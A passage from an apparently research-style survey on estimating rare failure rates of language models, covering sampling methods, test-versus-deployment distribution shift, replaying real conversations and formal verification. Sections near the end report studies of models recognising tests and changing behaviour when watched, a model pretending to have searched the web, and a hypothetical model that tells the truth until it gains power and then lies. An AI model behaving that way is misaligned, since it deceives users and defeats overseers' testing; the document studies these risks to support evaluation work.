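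The estimate relies on the two parts varying independently, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If a large value in one part always comes with a small value in the other, the artificial lists include combinations that the model never produces, and the estimate is too high. If a rare phrase makes both parts extreme and no sampled input contains that phrase, the estimate can be far too low.

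Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation deserves more work, because developers could train a model to lower the estimate, which might prevent failures that no search can find. They also suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in deployment, to catch a model that behaves well only in tests. But a trigger of five specific tokens has a probability of about 10^-25 if tokens are random, far below the probabilities in their experiments.

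The methods' ranking depends on how researchers score estimation errors. Wu and Hilton used the penalty r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

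In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also propose a new estimation method, again with random inputs and a fixed output for each. It breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with a population of activity lists, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies them, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats. If one list in ten survives each round and it takes nine rounds to reach the target, the estimate is 0.1^9, or one in a billion.

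If overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, the new method performs better than recombination on two of the three models and ties on the third. If underestimates are much worse, recombination performs better because it tends to estimate too high. The new method assumes that a simple fitted distribution describes the model's internal activity even at the extremes. This assumption failed on random strings of hexadecimal characters, and some estimates were far too low.

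### Rare outputs from a single prompt

Even if the prompt never changes, a model that usually refuses may occasionally comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 replies to each. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, taking only the most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
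|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model graded the replies, so its false alarms could inflate these figures. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the real false-alarm rate was much lower, at least on Olmo's replies.

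To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the outputs. They make a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that separates harmful examples from harmless ones. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, so about 500 replies are enough to estimate a probability of around 10^-4.

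An estimate for one prompt does not carry over to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They therefore estimate the risk for many prompts and, like Jones and colleagues, use extreme value theory to forecast the risk for untested prompts.

Making an unsafe version this way requires examples of the failure, which may be too rare to collect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to make the failure more common without using any examples. They also study outputs for a fixed prompt. A separate score guides the training by rewarding steps towards the failure. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the score might reward any delete command. A penalty keeps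 the copy close to the original model so that the weights do not vary too much.

They tested this on more than 300 events, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In most tests, the event was a given word or word fragment appearing in the output. Estimates for such events are easy to check because the model gives the probability of the target token at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the target first appears, then averaging the sums over ordinary outputs, gives the true rate even if the target never appears in those outputs. For events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With only 128 outputs per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

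There is no such shortcut for harmful replies. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within about 10% by plain sampling takes around 10^11 outputs. Even at 0.04 cents per question, Roodman and Bye's estimate for a cheap model, those outputs would cost about $40 million. The method's accuracy on such rare harmful replies therefore remains largely unchecked.

### Splitting and editing outputs

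*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original model and a fixed prompt. The method pauses many replies partway through, copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drops some of the others.

Suppose there are 1,000 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten look dangerous. The ten have a total weight of 0.01. The tester replaces them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and cuts the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. The model then continues all 1,000 replies. If five of the copies end in failure and none of the other replies do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

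The estimate is right on average however the tester groups the replies, but bad grouping makes it very noisy. For one story prompt, the best groupings, which used the model's internal activity in the early stages, were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was worse still. Liu and colleagues compare the estimates with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 from about a million ordinary stories. Only about 13 of those stories were toxic, so the reference is too rough to confirm an error of a few per cent.

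The method has an advantage if the definition of a failure changes after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the same stories, their estimates stayed within 15% of the reference. Two methods aimed at the original definition underestimated the risk by about 60% at the lowest threshold when their samples were reused, because those samples contained too few of the stories that now counted as failures.

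Physicists and chemists have long studied rare events, such as molecules changing shape. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies two of their methods to a small model that writes children's stories. The prompt was fixed, and the rare event was a text that was unusually hard to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length.

The first method, transition path sampling, cuts a story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with a controlled bias towards harder text. Repeating this at different strengths of bias produces stories across the whole range of difficulty. The second method combines these samples and corrects for the bias to recover the original probabilities. Dorman and colleagues could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower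 than plain sampling could with about as many tokens. They could also examine the rare outputs, and found that many of the "hardest" stories repeated one syllable dozens of times.

This approach needs a score that rises gradually as an output approaches the failure. Dorman and colleagues note that if a failure has no such score, testers would have to construct a substitute. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on their own events, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5.

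### Clusters the search never reaches

All four methods for fixed prompts can miss a cluster of failures that has no visible connection to the others. Suppose a model can fail in a familiar way with probability 10^-9 and in an unrelated way with probability 10^-7. If the search finds only the familiar way, the estimate will be near 10^-9, about a hundred times too low.

Importance sampling is still right on average, because an occasional run reaches the second cluster and returns a huge estimate. But almost every run's estimate will be too low. Repeating the process may not expose the problem, since these runs produce similar estimates. Yang and colleagues warn that a standard check, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, can give a good result even when the search misses a cluster. Splitting partial replies has the same weakness if the ones that lead to the second cluster look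 harmless.

These methods replace coverage with the assumption that the failures the search finds lead it to all the failures that contribute much to the total. The 3/n bound from plain random tests doesn't need this assumption, so a tester can report it beside the estimate as a check on how wrong the estimate might be.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Good-Turing estimation uses the number of behaviours seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next observation will be a new behaviour. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 random customer requests into kinds, and 12 of the kinds contain a single request. The estimated probability that the next request will be of a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

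The reasoning is that any of the 1,000 requests could have arrived last. A request would then have been of a new kind only if no other request shared its kind, and that is true of 12 of them. If kind i has probability pᵢ, f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of requests, the average value of f₁/n is

sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

This is exactly the average probability that request n belongs to a kind that did not appear in the first n − 1 requests. The formula assumes that requests are drawn independently from one distribution, but the tester does not need to know how many kinds exist.

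Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this idea from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find, to fuzzing. A fuzzer is a tool that generates huge numbers of test inputs, usually by making random changes to existing files. Böhme ran one on a program that reads images. The kinds were the paths that inputs took through the program's code, combined with whether the program crashed:

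| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 × 10^-6 | 8 × 10^-7 |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No input had crashed the program, so any crash would count as a new kind of behavior. The chance of a crash on the next input therefore cannot exceed the chance of a new kind of behavior. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the Good-Turing estimate of the latter chance as an upper bound on the probability of exposing an error, but this estimate can be too low.

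The Good-Turing estimate comes with only a loose guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a theorem that the estimate is within 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ. For 63.6 million independent inputs and 95% confidence, that margin is about 6 × 10^-4, roughly 90 times the estimate. If none of those inputs caused a crash, the 3/n bound on the crash rate would be about 5 × 10^-8. For independent inputs, Good-Turing thus gives a looser bound on failures than counting clean tests. It is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing, because it indicates how much new behaviour further tests are likely to uncover.

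The share of paths found comes from a related formula, which estimates the number of unseen paths as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen twice. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, or 77.6% of an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the share found at 12 hours was probably about 91%.

One likely reason is that the fuzzer's inputs are not independent. When it finds a file that reaches new code, it makes further changes to that file, so one discovery can lead to many more. Ten minutes into the run, when inputs had exercised 70.5% of the program's statements, Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The estimates also cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files.

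Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare behaviours already seen contain almost all the information about those still unseen. Even if this is true, the estimate can mislead when failing and passing inputs are counted as the same kind. The faulty leap-year program, for example, has only two paths. Twenty random years will usually include several that take each path, so no path appears only once and the estimated chance of new behaviour is zero. Yet there is an 86% chance that the 20 include none of the 75 years that fail.

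With a language model, the tester has to decide what counts as a kind of behaviour. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups text by its form, so it counts paraphrases as different kinds and overestimates the share of unseen material. If every prompt is its own kind, the estimate is 100% however many tests the tester runs. If the kinds are as broad as "medical question", the estimate soon approaches zero, even if the model is wrong about a drug that no test has mentioned.

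One example is rarely enough to test a whole category, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of the deployment distribution lies in categories with fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

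## Whether a test distribution can represent real use

A random sample bounds a model's failure rate on the distribution it was drawn from, but users' requests come from a different one. Their requests vary with their daily concerns and change as they discover what a model can do. To make a claim about real use, a tester has to show that the test and deployment distributions are close, or work out how much the difference could change the failure rate.

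### What "representative" means

Software engineers call the deployment distribution of a program its operational profile. The idea is associated with John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories, whose *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) describes how to build such a profile and use it to decide how much to test each function. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone system in which answered voice calls to people without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and faxes 15%. A tester with 1,000 tests would assign 180, 170 and 150 of them to these operations. If testing then has to stop early to meet the schedule, the most-used operations will already have had the most tests.

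The University of Washington lecture notes *Operational profiles* define the term more strictly, as a probability density over the entire input space that best represents how inputs will arise during the software's lifetime. Musa's list is much easier to write, but it doesn't describe how inputs vary within each operation. A one-page fax and a 300-page fax both belong to the 15%. For a language model, a category such as "help with writing" specifies almost nothing about the input.

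A test distribution is exactly representative if every set of inputs has the same probability in testing as in deployment. Matching the shares of topics or languages is a much weaker condition. For example, a test suite could have the right proportion of medical questions even if they all came from textbooks, where questions are rarely worded the way patients write.

A claim about the failure rate requires only that the inputs that fail have the same total probability in the test distribution as in real use. But the tester doesn't know which inputs those are, so they have to show that the probabilities match for every set of inputs that might be the failing one.

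### Two ways to carry a failure rate over

Let test(x) be the probability of input x in testing and use(x) its probability in deployment. As before, F(x) is 1 if x fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in testing, so that use(x) ≤ c × test(x) for every x. Then

failure rate in use = sum of use(x) × F(x) ≤ c × sum of test(x) × F(x) = c × failure rate in tests

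After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in testing is about 0.1%. If c is 5, the bound for deployment is about 0.5%.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose testers draw years evenly from 1 to 9999 for the faulty leap-year program, while users ask equally often about each year from 2001 to 2100. Each of those hundred years is about 100 times as likely in use as in testing, so a test failure rate of 0.75% gives a bound of 75%. The failure rate in use is 1%, because only 2100 fails.

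The second formula uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

V = ½ × sum of |use(x) − test(x)|

V is also the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of inputs. The failing inputs form one such set, so the two failure rates differ by at most V.

This formula still holds when c is infinite because users send inputs that the tests could never produce. Suppose testers draw evenly from 1901 to 2099 and users from 1901 to 2100. V is then 0.5%. If every test passes and users see a failure rate of exactly 0.5%, that is the most the formula allows, so the bound cannot be improved without more information.

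### How small differences add up

Both formulas give weak results for long inputs. Suppose at each position in a prompt, users are at most 1.01 times as likely as testers to choose any given next token. Over 1,000 tokens, the ratio can compound to 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. A test bound of one in a million would then become a deployment bound of about 2%. Over a million tokens, the ratio could reach about 10^4,321.

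Total variation distance also grows with length, although it cannot exceed 100%. If the distributions differ by 0.1% at each token, they can differ by up to 63% over 1,000 tokens. If the tester knows only that the distance is 1%, no number of passed tests can support a bound below 1% on the failure rate in real use, because that 1% might consist entirely of failures.

These are worst cases. The ratio reaches 21,000 only for prompts in which users favour every token more than the testers did, and the bound is tight only if the failures are concentrated in those prompts. Some differences do not compound with length. If users ask twice as many medical questions as the testers did but word them the same way, c is 2 however long the questions are.

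Testers cannot calculate c or V directly from samples, because almost every long prompt appears only once. But they can show that V is large. If a detector flags a share a of test inputs and a share b of real ones, V must be at least a − b, because the probability of the flagged set differs by that much between the two distributions. If the detector finds no difference, V could still be large, because a better detector might find one.

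### What is known about real inputs

AI companies have most of the data on real use, and they mainly publish the share of requests in each category. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80%, and programming for a relatively small share. By contrast, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the company's Economic Index, found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. A test distribution that represents one company's users may therefore fit another's badly.

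Usage also changes over time. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% during Chatterji and colleagues' study period, which ended in July 2025. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this change to winter holidays and an influx of casual users.

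The two formulas give very different results for that shift. If work made up the other 46% in both months, the total variation distance between the category shares is 7%, so the failure rate could have risen from zero in November to as much as 7% in February. But no category grew by more than a factor of 1.2, so if requests within each category stayed the same, the failure rate could have risen by at most a fifth of its November value.

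Requests within the categories probably changed as well, since the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations. Still, almost all the tasks had appeared in Anthropic's earlier samples, which suggests that each task's share of conversations was changing faster than the set of tasks.

The mix of requests also changes with the time of day, the day of the week and the time of year. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends (Cowork is Anthropic's product for longer tasks). Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A model that often gets tax questions wrong could look reliable when tested on a sample from May.

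A test distribution may also differ from real use in language. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, so an English-only test suite would miss most of what these users send.

The published figures leave out important kinds of use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but excludes business accounts and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

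Outside researchers can also use public chat logs. The best known is WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to let their conversations be published. It contains users' actual wording, which category shares do not, but its users were volunteers talking to models that are now obsolete.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can reuse real inputs instead of describing and imitating them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used an automatic grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, they ran the same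 grader on its real conversations to check the forecasts based on those replies.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. One alternative method used hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and another assumed the previous model's rates would continue.

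| What the team compared | Replayed conversations | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of change, for banned content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 92% | 54% with hard prompts |
| Types of banned content with the better rate forecast for GPT-5.4 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 with hard prompts |
| All types of misbehaviour with the better rate forecast for GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 with the previous model's rates |
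| Average error in estimated rates | 1.75-fold with recent conversations | 2.44-fold with WildChat |

Replay was much better than hard prompts at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. Overall, it was no better than assuming nothing would change, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which is where a forecast is most useful.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median prediction error of 1.5-fold across the releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was about 21-fold, for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

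Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the live product, not from a change in what users wrote. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying conversations from GPT-5.4's own users through GPT-5.4, which removes any difference in prompts. They estimate that with a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The shift in prompts between two successive models thus had a far smaller effect than the worst-case ratio of 21,000 would allow. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only 20 behaviours common enough to measure.

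The sample also left out business accounts, requests from other software, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore provide little evidence about files, one of the largest parts of the input space. Each test covered only one reply, so it could not show how users would respond to the new model over several turns.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations.

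Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites the agents acted on have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools, based on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. A separate model then compared real sessions with imitations to identify the real ones. At first it mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, this happened 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

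### New uses

Releasing a model can change what people ask for. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Users also double the number of distinct kinds of task they have tried within six months of signing up. People mostly used Claude for conversations in mid-2025, but a year later it was increasingly carrying out long tasks on its own.

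If a share u of requests belongs to a new use that the tests did not include, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is u plus whatever the tests allow for the rest. With 7.8% of messages untested, the bound cannot fall below 7.8%. Replaying old conversations does not help, because nobody asked the old model to do something it could not do. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in a model's abilities.

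Before releasing a feature widely, a developer can release it to a small group, sample their requests, and test the model on those. The developer then has data on how people use the feature instead of guesses, but the first users may differ from later ones. On Claude.ai, people who signed up a year earlier have 38% of their conversations about personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users.

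### People who choose inputs to cause failures

Attackers choose inputs that make a model fail, so an input's probability in testing is almost no guide to its probability in use. If attackers put a hidden five-token trigger in one of every 10,000 requests, the trigger is about 10^21 times as common in use as in tests that choose tokens at random.

The second formula is more reassuring, because attackers who send one request in 10,000 and always succeed add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A developer who cares about the average quality of answers could accept that. But if the failure is giving instructions for a weapon, an average over all requests is the wrong measure, because every attacker gets the instructions.

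The attackers' share is also unstable, because a prompt that works can spread online within hours. Past conversations contain only attacks that people devised against earlier models. OpenAI recommends using replay together with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Red-teamers can find failures that no random sample would contain, but their success rate depends on their own skill and effort, and a more persistent attacker may succeed more often.

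### Models that recognise tests

Under the second formula, the worst case is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because its failures lie exactly where the two distributions differ. If test inputs and real inputs have the same distribution, no model can tell them apart, so measuring how well models recognise tests is one way to measure how unrepresentative the tests are.

Researchers usually show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

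*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models, 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that worked well for one could work badly for another.

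When models rate how much a transcript looks like real use, their scores partly reflect features that have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written the replies. Every model they tried rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The study corrects for some of this effect, but a detector can still respond to style.

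Format also affects whether a model recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, of which 24 recognised tests better than chance. The best scored 0.714, below the human score of 0.819. On prompts that separated an exam-like format from the prompt's purpose, the best score fell to 0.622. One Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had mostly been recognising the exam-like format.

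Even if a model recognises tests only by their format, that is a warning to the tester, because it means real users write differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The total variation distance between these tests and real use is therefore at least about 93%, so the second formula gives no useful bound. The model labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the rate for real ones.

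Recognition distorts results only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions:

| What the prompt told the model | Average share of harmful requests it complied with |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Telling the models about a grader lowered their compliance by about five percentage points, which made them look safer. But telling them that the situation was real lowered compliance even more, so they were not simply behaving well because they were watched. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model. A model may also respond differently when it is told about a test than when it infers that it is being tested.

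Testers can check whether a model's text shows that it has recognised a test, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of turns in behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test although its text did not mention one. Its text mentioned a test in only 1.1% of turns. The internal signal seems to be common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent test and deployment prompts differently in at least some layers.

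Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, but it works only for situations that have already occurred. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, no matter how realistic the files and tools were.

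### Conditions that nobody can test beforehand

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that this problem has no solution. Arvan starts from the practically infinite number of situations a language model could face, of which researchers can observe only a tiny part. Some situations are also impossible to test safely, such as a model having real power over critical infrastructure.

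Arvan then compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit everything anyone could observe before that date. Arvan concludes that no research, including studies of a model's internal workings, can show which rule a model has learned until it is too late. On this view, people can control AI systems only as they control one another, through incentives, deterrence and policing.

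One objection is that Arvan's argument would also rule out trusting bridges. Any finite evidence fits infinitely many rules, including the rule that bridges stand until a certain date and then collapse, yet people have good reason to cross them. A defender of Arvan can answer that engineers know why a bridge stands, whereas nobody understands a large neural network in comparable detail. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on how well people currently understand these models. That understanding could improve, so the answer does not show that the task is impossible.

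Even if many harmful rules fit the data, it takes a further argument to show that the model may well have learned one, because infinitely many rules can together have a very small probability. Training may favour simple rules, and a rule with an exception for a particular date is more complicated than one without. But nobody has measured how strongly training disfavours such exceptions. A model might also learn a general rule of behaving differently when nobody can correct it, which is not especially complicated.

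The date in the example is easy to test, because a tester can tell the model that it is 2 January 2026, or any other date. Real power is harder to test, because the tester has to simulate it and the model may detect the simulation. If a model cannot tell a simulation from the real situation, testing it in the simulation is informative, however dangerous the real situation would be. Arvan's argument is therefore strongest for models that are good at detecting tests, and the measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer models are better at this.

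A developer can also avoid relying on the model's behaviour in untested conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence and that nobody yet understands AI components well enough to supply the rest. They propose surrounding these components with simpler systems, some of them conventional software, that check their behaviour and intervene if necessary. The safety claim then depends mainly on these simpler systems. This approach suits a model that controls a valve with known safe limits, but it is less convincing for a model that advises a government, because no simple program can recognise bad advice.

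Arvan's argument shows that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a model is safe in conditions that no test resembles. Testers can still bound the failure rate for conditions they have sampled.

### Restricting the domain first

Another way to make tests representative is to restrict where and when a system operates. In automated driving, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A system for traffic jams might operate only on motorways, below 60 km/h, in daylight and without heavy rain. Its tests then need to represent only those conditions and can leave out snowy mountain roads.

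Restricting a system to a domain helps only if the system detects when it leaves that domain and hands over control or stops safely. Suppose 5% of the requests to a refund chatbot are about something else, and a filter catches 98% of them. The requests it misses, 0.1% of the total, still reach the model, and tests on refund questions do not cover them. The overall failure rate could be up to 0.1 percentage points higher than the tests suggest.

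A car can measure its speed, and a map shows which road it is on, but other conditions are harder to check. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard for a self-driving car often needs AI itself to perceive other vehicles, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the system it checks. One remedy they examine is dividing the domain into much smaller ones, which they call micro-ODDs. For text, even the domain's boundary is unclear. The message "My refund hasn't arrived and I can't pay for my insulin" is both a question about a refund and a report of a medical emergency.

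The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar starting point, because it reviews a medical device for a stated intended use. In November 2024, its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed devices that contain generative AI. The FDA asked the panel what evidence manufacturers should provide before sale, and how they should manage risks and monitor performance after sale. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative AI devices for mental health. Neither meeting created binding rules.

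An intended use limits what the manufacturer claims, but it doesn't stop people from typing messages outside it. A chatbot intended for mild anxiety will eventually receive a message from someone who has taken an overdose. The manufacturer has to test the chatbot on such messages or reliably redirect them, even if they are too rare to appear in a representative sample. Monitoring after sale can reveal how the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution, but only once patients are already using the device.

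### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Article 9 requires developers to test such a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose.

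These rules apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, grading exams and assessing creditworthiness. The second is AI in products that already need safety checks by an outside body, such as many medical devices. The rules do not cover general-purpose models as such, but a company that builds a high-risk system on one must make that system comply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including adversarial testing, but the Act does not require their test data to represent real use.

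Neither requirement has taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The word "probabilistic" allows a developer to meet the Act's testing rule with a bound on the failure rate. ControlAI's proposed rule leaves unclear whether such a bound would be enough. Setting the threshold in advance also prevents a developer from choosing one to fit the results. But the Act sets no number for the threshold and no measure of how close the test data must be to real use. A company that screens job applications can sample real applications and check how the mix changes from month to month, but it would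 still have to decide how large a difference is compatible with "sufficiently representative". If the total variation distance between the test distribution and real use were 7%, the failure rate in real use could be up to 7 percentage points higher than in testing, far above a threshold of 0.1%.

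## Proofs that cover whole sets of inputs

A bound from random tests applies to real use only if the tests resemble that use. A proof that a program is correct on every input needs no test distribution, and it can cover an enormous input space. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues proved that a fast Java routine correctly sorts every list of 32-bit integers with up to 2^31 − 256 entries (*Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, 2024). There are about 10^20,687,000,000 such lists, while OpenAI's size limit allows at most about 10^1,233,000,000 different requests. The size of the input space therefore can't be what prevents a similar proof for a language model.

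### How one argument covers every list

Insertion sort is a simpler routine that takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. It turns 5, 2, 9, 1 into 2, 5, 9, 1, leaves the 9 where it is, and then moves the 1 to the front. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) includes a version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. Its formal specification has two conditions:

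- The final list is in ascending order.
- It contains the same values as the original list, each the same number of times.

Without the second condition, a program that replaced every item with zero would count as correct.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a step. For insertion sort, the invariant is that the first i items are in order and the list still contains its original values. It is true at the start, when i is 1, because a single item is always in order. If it is true for i items, it is true for i + 1 after the program puts the next item in its place. When i reaches the length of the list, the invariant is the same as the specification. The proof doesn't depend on particular values, so it covers every list.

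The same approach would expose the fault in the leap-year program, because the proof would fail for century years not divisible by 400.

Failed proofs have exposed faults in widely used software. TimSort is the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android, and runs on billions of devices. It divides a list into sorted stretches and relies on each stretch being longer than the next two combined. To maintain this, it checked only the last three stretches. When de Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues tried to prove that this was enough, they found that it was not, and built a list that made the program crash. They then proved that checking the last four stretches makes the program correct.

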